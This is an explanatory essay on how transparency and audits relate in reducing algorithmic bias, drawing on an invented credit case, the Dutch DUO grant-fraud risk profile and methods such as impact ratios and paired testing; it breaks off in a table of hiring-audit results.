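# Transparency and audits in reducing AI bias: why they are linked and how far each depends on the other

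## What do transparency, audit and accountability mean here?

Algorithmic bias is unfairness between groups of people, such as men and women or black and white applicants, in the decisions that an organisation makes with the help of software. Banks use such software to decide on credit, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to allocate benefits. Much of it relies on machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to records of past cases instead of writing the decision rule by hand. The resulting rule can be too complex for even its developers to follow. Policies against bias usually demand both that organisations make their decisions transparent and that someone audit those decisions regularly.

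"Transparency", "audit" and "bias" each have several meanings, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Ana Reyes, a dental hygienist, applies for a $12,000 car loan from Harbour Credit, a lender in the United States. Harbour scores her application with a model that its developers fitted to the past decisions of Harbour's loan officers. The inputs include income, occupation, ZIP code, length of residence and length of credit history, but not sex, race or age. Her score falls below the cut-off, so Harbour refuses the loan.

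### Who learns what about the refusal?

Disclosure is information about a system that an organisation publishes or gives to the people the system affects. Harbour might state on its website that a model scores every application, list the inputs and report how often the model errs. Reyes, a reporter or a rival lender can read that page, but it contains nothing specific to Reyes's application.

Access is what an auditor may see or query, whether or not the public can see it. Under a confidentiality agreement, Harbour could let an auditing firm run test applications through the model or inspect the code and loan records. The firm would learn a great deal about the system without Reyes learning anything new.

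An explanation is an account of why a system reached a particular decision, or of which inputs drive its decisions in general. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues the regulation, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender must give these reasons even if its model is too complex to understand. Writing that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. But under the CFPB's official interpretation, lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Harbour may write "length of residence" without telling Reyes whether she has moved too often or how much it mattered. Her letter is a disclosure, since it reaches the person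 affected, and its content is a partial explanation.

Writers on algorithms group transparency, audit and accountability in different ways. Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023), in *State of the Evidence*, a review for the Open Government Partnership, found no uniform vocabulary. One common definition, from Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska, equates algorithmic transparency with disclosure that lets interested parties monitor, check or criticise a system. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's definition requires both access, meaning that outside experts can inspect the code and data, and explanation, meaning that people can understand the outcomes. Harbour's web page might satisfy the first definition, but it could not satisfy the second, however long it was.

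The difference matters because systems are opaque for different reasons. Valderrama and colleagues list three, taken from Jenna Burrell: deliberate secrecy, readers who lack the skill to read code, and models too complex for human reasoning to follow. If Harbour published its source code, it would end the secrecy, but Reyes still couldn't read the code, and an expert who could might still be unable to tell her why she did not get the loan.

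### What is an audit, and who carries it out?

An audit is a systematic check of a system against a stated standard. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, similarly define it as a systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria. An analyst who maps Harbour's refusals by neighbourhood to see what turns up is exploring rather than auditing, because the analyst did not start from a test that Harbour can pass or fail.

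*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into four stages. For Harbour, the auditor would first identify who might be harmed and how (say, women who are refused loans they could repay), then state the expectation (approval rates for men and women should be within some margin of each other), then measure, and finally report to people who can act on the result. An outcome audit does the measuring by comparing results between groups, without looking inside the system. Other audits need more access. The types of access are black-box (queries and outputs only), white-box (the model's internals) and outside-the-box (the data, code and documents around the model).

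Some definitions are stricter. Birhane and colleagues count an assessment as an audit only if it aims at accountability and is done by people separate from the team that built the system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of AI audits, requires an independent auditor and systematic adherence to a standard or certification. Most of the audits it covers had no external auditor, and more than 66% were concepts or proposals. Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, narrows the term differently, describing auditing in an interview with Scheffler (*Opening AI's black box*, 2026) as a way to study a system without direct access to its internals. The broad definition is more useful for sorting out policies, since laws use the word for everything from a company's self-assessment to a government inspection. But under that definition, "Harbour has had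 an audit" conveys very little unless readers also know who the auditor was and what they could see.

Internal auditors work for Harbour, ideally outside the team that built the model. They can see every component before launch, when faults are cheapest to fix, but they depend on the company whose product they judge. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* concludes that an internal audit cannot by itself produce public accountability, because a company can use it to support assurances that no outsider can verify.

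A commissioned auditor is a separate firm that Harbour hires. The contract sets what the firm examines and often who may read the findings. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit by a hired auditor. Critics questioned the auditor's independence and the audit's scope, and the German Marshall Fund notes that readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safeguards for auditors of the leading AI companies that would also suit a lender's auditor: mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and audit roles.

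An outside auditor has no contract with Harbour. University researchers, newspapers and campaign groups choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they usually struggle to get information, and Birhane and colleagues warn that they are vulnerable to corporate retaliation. A regulator is also an outsider, but the law may entitle it to demand Harbour's records, so an auditor can have both independence and access. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors on a scale from self-review, through a firm paid by the audited company, to an auditor who is appointed and paid by another party and has enforceable rights of access.

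The names internal, commissioned and outside are plain descriptions, and they avoid a muddle in the literature. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, caution that "external" and "third party" shift their meaning from one author to the next. The firm that Harbour hires has a different label in each of four well-known accounts:

| Source | Harbour's own audit team | A firm that Harbour hires | A newspaper with no ties to Harbour |
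|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third-party |
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |
| Raji and colleagues | first party | third party | external oversight, by convention not an audit |
| German Marshall Fund | first-party | second-party | third-party |

A law that calls for a "third-party audit" could therefore mean a consultant on the company's payroll or someone the company has never met.

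### When is an organisation accountable?

Accountability is a relationship in which an organisation must justify its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Researchers on algorithms borrowed the idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who wrote about European Union institutions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens calls the organisation the actor and its judge the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a journalist. The actor must first inform the forum about its conduct, and often explain and justify it. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum may pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

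Suppose a state regulator asks Harbour for its approval rates by sex, and Harbour has to answer. The regulator then asks why the model uses occupation and whether occupation predicts repayment at all, finds the reply weak, and orders Harbour to change the model or pay a fine. This is accountability in the full sense. Harbour's web page falls short of this because it is addressed to nobody in particular and no reader can make Harbour answer a question about it. Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite of accountability, because forums need information, but not as enough, because openness does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum.

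Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last stage. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He then broadens "sanctions" to "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress even though they cannot punish anyone, and bad publicity can end a career without any formal penalty.

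The forum that exposes a fault may not be the one that acts on it. Public audit offices can uncover waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so parliaments have to press for them. AI auditors are mostly in the same position. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes a limit of auditing in general, which is that an audit produces information that forums must then work to understand and apply. If a commissioned auditor finds that Harbour's model disadvantages women and gives the report to Harbour's managers, only the first stage has begun, and the forum is the company itself.

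### What counts as bias?

An audit for bias may test whether people who are alike in everything except a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment) are treated differently, or whether results differ between groups. In American law, the corresponding theories of harm are called disparate treatment and disparate impact. The legal concept of disparate treatment can also include a lender's use of stand-ins for the attribute.

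An auditor could test Harbour for different treatment by submitting Reyes's application twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's, and comparing the scores. To test for different results, the auditor would compare approval rates. If Harbour approves 600 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the rates are 60% and 42%. The impact ratio for women, which is their selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is then 0.7.

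Neither result can be inferred from the other. Harbour's model has no input for sex, so the paired applications must receive identical scores, yet women get far fewer loans. Harbour could close the gap by setting a lower cut-off for women, but it would then treat a man and a woman with the same finances differently. The gap alone doesn't prove unfairness, since the two groups of applicants may differ in income or debt. Whether a lender should be held accountable for such differences is a legal and moral question that counting loans cannot resolve.

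### Why does deleting a protected attribute not remove its influence?

A proxy is an input that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated. Names on a résumé can reveal gender, and so can a combination of inputs, such as someone's browsing history (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, a researcher at the lender Upstart, adds ZIP codes, surnames and occupations.

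A proxy could have cost Reyes her loan. Suppose Harbour's loan officers used to refuse women more often than men with the same finances. A model that imitates their decisions will fit the records better if it uses sex, but Harbour deletes that column before building the model. Most dental hygienists are women, so the old records also show that hygienists were refused more often than their finances would predict. The fitting procedure therefore gives the occupation a negative weight, which reproduces the old decisions more closely, without anyone at Harbour choosing it. A male hygienist loses the same number of points, so the paired applications reveal nothing, but the penalty affects far more women than men. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) works through a similar case, in which a bank removes gender from its data but the "relationship" field still indicates it.

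An input can strongly indicate group membership in only one part of its range. Sharma's example is length of credit history as a proxy for age. Suppose that one in ten of Harbour's applicants is over 65, but four in five of those with more than 45 years of credit history are. Learning that an applicant has such a history raises the odds that they are over 65 from 1:9 to 4:1. This 36-fold increase is the Bayes factor, which is also how many times more common such a history is among over-65s than among everyone else. A correlation across all applicants could miss this, because a six-year history reveals much less about age. Sharma's test therefore looks for the most revealing range of values and applies the same Bayes factor threshold to every group. A fixed cut-off of 95% membership would require a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for one that makes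 up 3%, so it would miss proxies for small minorities.

Harbour could weaken this proxy by recording every history above, say, 20 years as 20. The model would keep some useful information about borrowers but lose most of what indicates old age. Combinations of inputs are harder to deal with, since each input may seem harmless on its own. A proxy may also be a legitimate input. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, yet lenders and their regulators generally accept them. For this reason, a narrower definition, which Sharma attributes to the US Federal Reserve, covers only inputs that predict the outcome solely through their link with the group. Under that definition, Reyes's occupation would be a proxy only if it had no bearing on repayment except through its link with her sex.

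Intent now matters a great deal in American credit law. For decades Regulation B recognised claims based on unequal results, but an amended version, in effect since July 21, 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover them. Neutral criteria still count as discrimination if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or disfavour people on a protected ground, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) shows in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an advocate's account that quotes the old and new texts. Two lawsuits are challenging the amendment. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced the later one for the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs. Federal housing law still covers unequal results in mortgages, and some states' laws cover them in other loans.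 Reyes wanted a car, so the housing law does not help her. Unless her state has such a law, or a federal court rejects the CFPB's reading of the Act, the gap between 60% and 42% gives her no claim by itself, though Harbour must still send her its reasons.

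## Why is each said to need the other?

Policy documents usually treat transparency and auditing as steps towards accountability, with one building on the other. The *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) gives the clearest American statement of this view. It was published by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, and draws on more than 1,400 public comments. The report describes accountability as a chain. Documentation, disclosures and access first support independent evaluations, including audits, and the evaluations then contribute to consequences such as liability, regulation and lost customers. If Harbour Credit, the invented lender, opened its loan records, an auditor could compare approval rates, and the comparison could give a regulator grounds to act.

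Goodman writes that "[d]isclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." But the report's eight recommendations include separate ones on audits and disclosure, and Goodman tells policymakers not to hesitate to consider them independently, since each would help. This is a weaker position than the common slogan that neither audits nor disclosure works without the other.

A group of experts appointed by the European Commission made a similar link in its 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the passage on accountability, which gives a key role to auditability, meaning that someone can assess the algorithms, data and design processes. In a companion passage, the experts ask organisations to open up their data and systems and to explain decisions in a way that suits the audience. The EU's AI Act puts this pairing into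 law. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to keep technical documentation and logs, and an assessment will have to show that the system conforms to the rules before it goes on sale. Verma and colleagues hold that a system can be auditable whether or not it is transparent or explainable, but they also call both qualities critical contributors to auditability, which leaves open how much of either an audit needs.

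### Which claims make up the link?

The link consists of four claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

1. An audit needs information about the system.
2. Repairing a bias requires knowledge of its cause.
3. Disclosure needs an audit before anyone can believe it.
4. Audit findings need to reach someone able to act.

Claim 1 assumes that the organisation holds facts that the auditor needs and cannot get elsewhere. An auditor who established bias without any help from the organisation would refute it. The claim is close to a truism if "information" means some record of who applied and what they got, but far more doubtful if it means an explanation of how the model reaches its decisions. The German Marshall Fund points out that an audit can substitute for transparency and explainability, because auditors investigate the system instead of relying on its developers to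 explain it. Some courts have nevertheless ruled against systems that nobody could check.

Claim 2 has two premises, that the same gap can have different causes and that different causes call for different repairs. If women get fewer loans from Harbour because its model penalises dental hygienists, removing occupation from the inputs would help, but it would not change the gap if the cause were that the women who apply have more debt. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that correcting a gap that legitimate features explain may make the system less useful. A repair that worked whatever the cause and did no comparable damage would refute the claim. Separate cut-offs for men and women require no diagnosis, but they don't refute the claim because they introduce unequal treatment.

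Suppose Harbour publishes an error rate of 4%. Both premises of claim 3 apply, since Harbour has an interest in a flattering figure and readers cannot test it. Releasing the loan records would let readers check the figure, but anyone who checked it against a stated standard would be carrying out an audit. A better counterexample would be a disclosure that proves its own accuracy, or a penalty for false statements so effective that unaudited figures were reliable.

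Even if claim 3 is true, the mere existence of an audit is poor evidence. When US regulators settle privacy cases, they often require the company to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme. According to the German Marshall Fund, Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although several court rulings had gone against the company during the same period. These assessments compare a firm with its own goals, which is an easier test than a standard set by someone else.

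Claim 4 rests on the assumption that auditors usually lack the power to change a system and that owners will not always change it unprompted. Evidence that companies routinely fix what private audits uncover, without outside pressure, would count against this assumption. The example of Facebook, now Meta, supports it. The company commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors' 89-page final report in 2020 was scathing. The chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and nobody could compel it to do more. The German Marshall Fund judged that damage to the company's reputation was not enough to force the reforms. Claim 4 does not require publication, because a confidential report to a regulator with the power to fine would satisfy it. New York City's law on hiring software, by contrast, relies on published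 results.

### What do critics of transparency dispute?

Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary to hold an automated system accountable. It is insufficient because even experts cannot always predict from code how a program will behave, the code of a learning system reveals little without the data, and an outsider cannot tell whether the published program is the one that made the decision.

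Disclosing the rule is unnecessary because an agency can use cryptography to prove that it followed the rule. Before deciding any cases, the agency publishes a commitment to its rule, a string of digits that reveals nothing about the rule but prevents the agency from substituting another one later. With each decision, the agency issues a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the committed rule, applied to this person's data, gives this result. The person can verify the proof without seeing the rule, and a court could order the agency to reveal it.

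If this worked in practice, the disclosure would prove itself, which would be a problem for claim 3. But it would prove only that the agency applied one rule, fixed in advance, to everybody, and a biased rule would pass that test as easily as a fair one. Kroll and colleagues recognise this and propose that designers also build in and prove substantive properties such as non-discrimination. Someone still has to choose the property, and a proof about the rule does not cover what staff do with its output.

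Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a broader objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They say the ideal of transparency assumes that whoever sees a system will understand it, and that whoever understands it can control it. They doubt both assumptions. An organisation can hide the important facts in a mass of disclosed material, and readers who learn of a harm may have no power over the organisation that causes it. A system may also change after the disclosure, and its behaviour depends on the people who use it as well as on its code. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend examining the people and machines together instead of only the program.

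This objection weakens the case for public disclosure more than the case for auditing. An auditor who can question staff and follow cases from application to outcome does roughly what they ask for, and claim 4 already includes the concession that knowledge without power changes little. Still, the objection applies to any auditor who examines only the model.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that discrimination can be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. A loan officer who turns down a woman may hide the reason or not know it. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one input and rerun the decision as many times as they like. The people who build the algorithm also choose which outcome it should predict, which inputs it may consider and which past cases it is trained on. If the law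 requires organisations to record those choices, a court can examine them one by one, even if the finished model is too complex to read.

If Harbour discards its training data and overwrites old versions of the model, the advantage over the loan officer mostly disappears. The argument therefore supports claim 1, provided that "information" means records and access, not an intelligible explanation. It also applies only to the part of a decision that the algorithm makes.

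### What happened when everyone could read the rules?

In the Netherlands, the education agency DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to decide whom to investigate for claiming the grant while really living at home. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, put the number of students it scored at more than 350,000. The profile involved no machine learning. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report whose title means "preventing bias", gives the formula:

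risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on the type of education and runs from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for those in the lowest levels of vocational training. R2 comes from a table that combines the student's age with the distance to the parents' address. R3 adds points for certain discrepancies in the age and address records. If R2 and R3 add up to 70 for two students of the same age who live equally far from their parents, the one in the lowest levels of vocational training scores 84, which DUO classed as very high risk, and the one at university scores 56, which it classed as average.

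The three main criteria (education, age and distance) had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings. Yet Algorithm Audit, the non-profit that DUO hired to investigate, found no sign that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaign groups had warned DUO that these criteria might produce bias. However, the education minister, Eppo Bruins, acknowledged in a letter to parliament in late 2024 (Ministerie van OCW, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*) that the ministry and DUO had not done enough about earlier signals of undesirable effects.

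DUO was also examined between 2012 and 2022, through yearly reports on effectiveness, privacy audits and checks on misuse of the grant, but none of these measured bias. In 2019, after a scandal over false fraud accusations against parents who received childcare benefits, DUO asked whether the profile discriminated directly. It correctly concluded that origin was not among the criteria, but apparently did not ask whether the criteria acted as proxies for origin. So for a decade DUO had public criteria and regular audits, which is more or less what policies against bias demand, and the combination failed because no audit compared students by origin.

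The suspicion came from appeals. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that, according to lawyers who defended students against DUO, 367 of the 376 students they defended (97.6%) had a migration background. This count cannot show how DUO selected students, because people who hire a lawyer may differ from people who simply pay. Still, it led the minister at the time to halt the profile immediately.

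Measuring the bias took another eleven months, mainly because DUO held no data on its students' origins. Such gaps are common because EU privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. The consultants PwC analysed neighbourhoods instead. They judged it plausible that applicants in areas with many residents of migrant origin had received more checks than their risk scores would predict, and on that basis the government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. Algorithm Audit had rejected the use of postcode statistics because students may not resemble the other people in their postcode. Despite having DUO's scores, more than 125 internal documents and two workshops with staff, Algorithm Audit still could not determine in its first report whether the profile disadvantaged students with a migration background. It lacked information about the students, which more openness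 about the formula could not have supplied.

That information arrived on May 6, 2024, when the national statistics office provided group-level figures on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Until then, as Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) explains, investigators had worked from surnames and estimates. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students of non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin, using the 2014 data:

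| Stage of the process | Non-European background compared with Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The profile rates the student high risk | 2.0 times as often |
| Staff select the student for a home visit | 6.2 times as often |
| The student gets a home visit that finds no misuse | 3.0 times as likely |

The cause of the first disparity was easy to trace. Students of non-European background were more likely to be in the lowest levels of vocational training and to live near their parents, and the profile gave extra points for both.

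The second is more troubling, because it arose mostly after the formula had scored the students. DUO's staff went through the scored lists by hand and chose whom to visit. Among students the profile had rated high risk, they picked those of non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials, but did not investigate how the disparity at this stage arose. Possible causes include the names and addresses shown on the lists, DUO's exemption of student houses from visits, and its instructions to look for students registered near their parents, although the score already counted distance. Students in the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average but received visits at 8.3 times the average rate.

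Staff followed no uniform protocol, so Algorithm Audit found it hard to reconstruct how they had chosen. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument rather well, because the auditors could trace the formula's bias to particular inputs, while the larger human contribution remained unexplained. It also supports Ananny and Crawford's advice, since an audit of the formula alone would have found the factor of 2.0 but missed the factor of 6.2.

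To test whether an auditor could have managed without data on origin, Holstege and colleagues ran a clustering program on the 2014 records. The program looks for groups of students whose risk ratings differ from everyone else's, without using any information about ethnicity. It found a group of about 35,000 students, half of whom the profile had rated high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two groups. They tended to be vocational students who lived close to home. An estimated 41% had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the other groups. The result is useful as a warning, and DUO could have obtained it at any time. But the program used only the three criteria in the profile, so its description of the group largely restates the rule, and only the statistics office's figures showed the students' origins.

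Nobody knows whether students of non-European background misused the grant more often than others, because DUO found most misuse through the biased process itself, and its random samples (387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017) are too small to tell. DUO drew the samples to estimate how much money it was losing, but they later helped to show that two of the profile's three criteria, age and type of education, lacked support. Algorithm Audit found no consistent link between either one and misuse in the samples.

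The findings had consequences because they reached people with power over DUO. On October 29, 2024, a Dutch court annulled DUO's decision against one student and threw out the evidence from the student's home visit, because DUO had obtained it through discriminatory selection. Bruins expected other cases to end the same way. He also reasoned that students could reopen closed cases, because the discrimination counted as a new fact that had come to light only through the two investigations. The Ministerie van OCW therefore announced that it would reverse every fine and recovery imposed through the old selection process between 2012 and June 2023. It expected this to affect about 10,000 students and set aside €61 million, accepting that some of the money would go to people who had cheated. The trade magazine Computable reported that in November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority also found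 DUO's use of the profile unlawful, because its criteria had no objective justification.

This case supports claim 2 less well than the other three. The minister stopped the profile before anyone had established why it was biased, and DUO switched to checking students at random, which removes the bias of the old selection whatever its source. Random checks are less efficient, however. In 2014 they found misuse in 3.6% of cases, compared with 38.9% for the profile-based process, so at those rates DUO needs about 28 random checks to find one case instead of fewer than three. DUO will need to know the cause of the bias if it wants to target its checks again, and the ministry has promised to test any new criteria for correlation with migration background. Whether DUO should try is now in dispute. According to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026), a state commission on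 discrimination and racism cited DUO in June 2026 when it advised the government to give up data-driven profiling in its services altogether.

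## What can an audit find when nobody can explain the decisions?

The auditors who examined DUO could read its whole formula, but for months they could not tell whether it disadvantaged students with a migration background. Other auditors do not know how a system works, but they can often establish bias if they can see what it decided about whom or send it test applications. They mainly compare outcomes between groups and submit paired applications, the two tests suggested for Harbour Credit.

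### How do auditors compare outcomes?

To compare outcomes, an auditor starts with a list of decisions that includes each applicant's group. The auditor then calculates each group's selection rate (people selected ÷ people who applied) and impact ratio (the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group).

Auditors of American hiring usually compare the impact ratio with 0.8. This threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. Such a ratio may prompt an investigation, but an employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

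The agencies called this a rule of thumb, and nobody should treat it as more than that. An employer that accepts 90% of men and 75% of women passes with a ratio of 0.83, even though it rejects women two and a half times as often as men. If it accepted 3% of men and 2% of women, it would fail with a ratio of 0.67, although the gap is only one percentage point.

The ratio also takes no account of how many people applied. If an employer selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.70, but two more women would raise it to 0.90. Auditors therefore check whether chance could plausibly have produced the gap, usually with a two-sample z-test. Let s₁ and n₁ be the selection rate and number of applicants for the most selected group, and s₂ and n₂ the same figures for the group of interest. The auditor finds the overall selection rate p, then divides the gap by the variation that chance alone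 would tend to produce:

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If both groups had the same chance of selection, z would fall that far from zero, in either direction, about one time in twenty. For the 20 men and 20 women, z is only about 1.0. With 50,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of 3.2, although the ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the gap serious. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the largest study of its kind, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) therefore count adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

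### Why does it matter which decisions are counted together?

Suppose that a vendor screens applicants for two jobs at different companies.

| | Selected from group X | Selected from group Y | Y's rate ÷ X's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Job B | 100 of 200 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 95 of 200 (47.5%) | 0.95 |

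An auditor who pools the two jobs finds a ratio of 0.95 and a z of about 0.6, neither of which is cause for concern. Taken alone, job B fails both tests, with a ratio of 0.70 and a z of about 2.5. Its overall selection rate is 135 out of 300, or 0.45, which makes the denominator of the formula 0.061, and dividing the gap of 0.15 by 0.061 gives the z.

In this example, group Y's higher selection rate in job A cancels out most of the gap in job B. But pooling can hide a problem even if no job has a higher selection rate for the disadvantaged group. If the selection rate in job A had been 50% for both groups, the pooled ratio would be 0.85, which still passes.

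The pooled figure measures how the vendor's products treat group Y overall. But a good overall figure does little to help someone from group Y who wants job B, and the company offering that job can't defend its hiring by pointing to another company's. The Guidelines assess adverse impact job by job for much the same reason.

### How does a paired test work?

In a paired test, the tester writes an application, copies it and changes one thing in the copy that signals group membership, such as the first name. The tester submits both versions, records the two decisions and repeats the exercise with many different applications. What matters is the number of pairs in which only one version succeeds. If b is the number of pairs in which only the man's version succeeded and c the number in which only the woman's did, the two should be about equal unless the name makes a difference. A simple test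 is:

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

If b is 40 and c is 10 in 1,000 pairs, z is 4.2, far more than chance would normally produce.

Social scientists developed this kind of testing for human employers, and with them it is laborious. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice, so researchers put randomly chosen names on similar résumés and compare the average response. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names got a callback 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with black-sounding names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. They estimated, in a result cited by Bommasani and colleagues, that employers discriminated against applicants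 with distinctively Black names for 7% of the positions.

Software is easier to test because the tester can submit the same file twice, changing only the signal being tested. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, a single pair with different results proves, without statistics, that the signal changed the decision in that case. The tester needs many pairs only to find out how often this happens. Systems whose output is partly random, including many language models, require repeated runs.

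*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) adapts the method to software that sorts résumés. It cites a recruiting tool at Amazon that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". A tester who knew nothing about the model could have caught this by submitting one résumé that mentioned a women's chess club and another that mentioned a chess club. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested language models that match résumés to job descriptions by varying the names. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in 11%. Paired tests can also reveal an effect of race or sex that is missing from a language model's stated reasons.

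A test that finds no bias shows much less than one that does. It covers only the signal that the tester chose, so swapping "man" for "woman" would miss Harbour's penalty for dental hygienists. The invented applications also don't show how many real people a bias affects.

Outsiders may be unable to run the test. In an interview with Smith (*Q&A*, 2026), Rishi Bommasani pointed out that anyone can try Google Search, but researchers can rarely access hiring tools without buying them.

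### What does each method require?

| | Outcome comparison | Paired testing |
|---|---|---|
| Records of real decisions | Yes | No |
| Group labels | For each applicant | No, because the tester chooses the signal |
| Number of cases | Enough in each group, for each job | One pair can be enough if the system has no randomness, otherwise many |
| Ability to submit applications | No | Yes |
| Explanation of the decisions | No | No |
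| What it can establish | Unequal results | Unequal treatment in response to the signal |

An audit therefore does not need an explanation of the system's decisions, but it does need either records and labels or access to the system for a tester. Usually only the organisation or its vendor can provide these.

Auditors in the United States may have fewer records to work with. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though other agencies could still apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Auditors can calculate impact ratios without the Guidelines. A companion proposal, which the law firm Constangy lists in *The Big Ten*, could affect them more because it would end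 the related record-keeping requirements. If employers stopped recording who applied, who was successful and which groups they belonged to, nobody could calculate the ratios afterwards.

### What did four million job applications show?

The vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied, pymetrics, screened applicants with online games instead of résumés. The games measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics built a model by comparing how at least 50 of the client's current employees played with how people picked at random from its database played. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, so employers were unlikely to look at applicants pymetrics didn't recommend.

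Bommasani and colleagues compared outcomes because the models received no name or other obvious signal of race that a tester could change in a paired test. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives a ratio of 0.90. Calculating a ratio for each position and averaging them gives a lower figure for Black applicants, 0.839, which is still above 0.8. The company's own researchers had published a pooled analysis in 2023 that also found nothing to prompt scrutiny.

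Position by position, the results were different:

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
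| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

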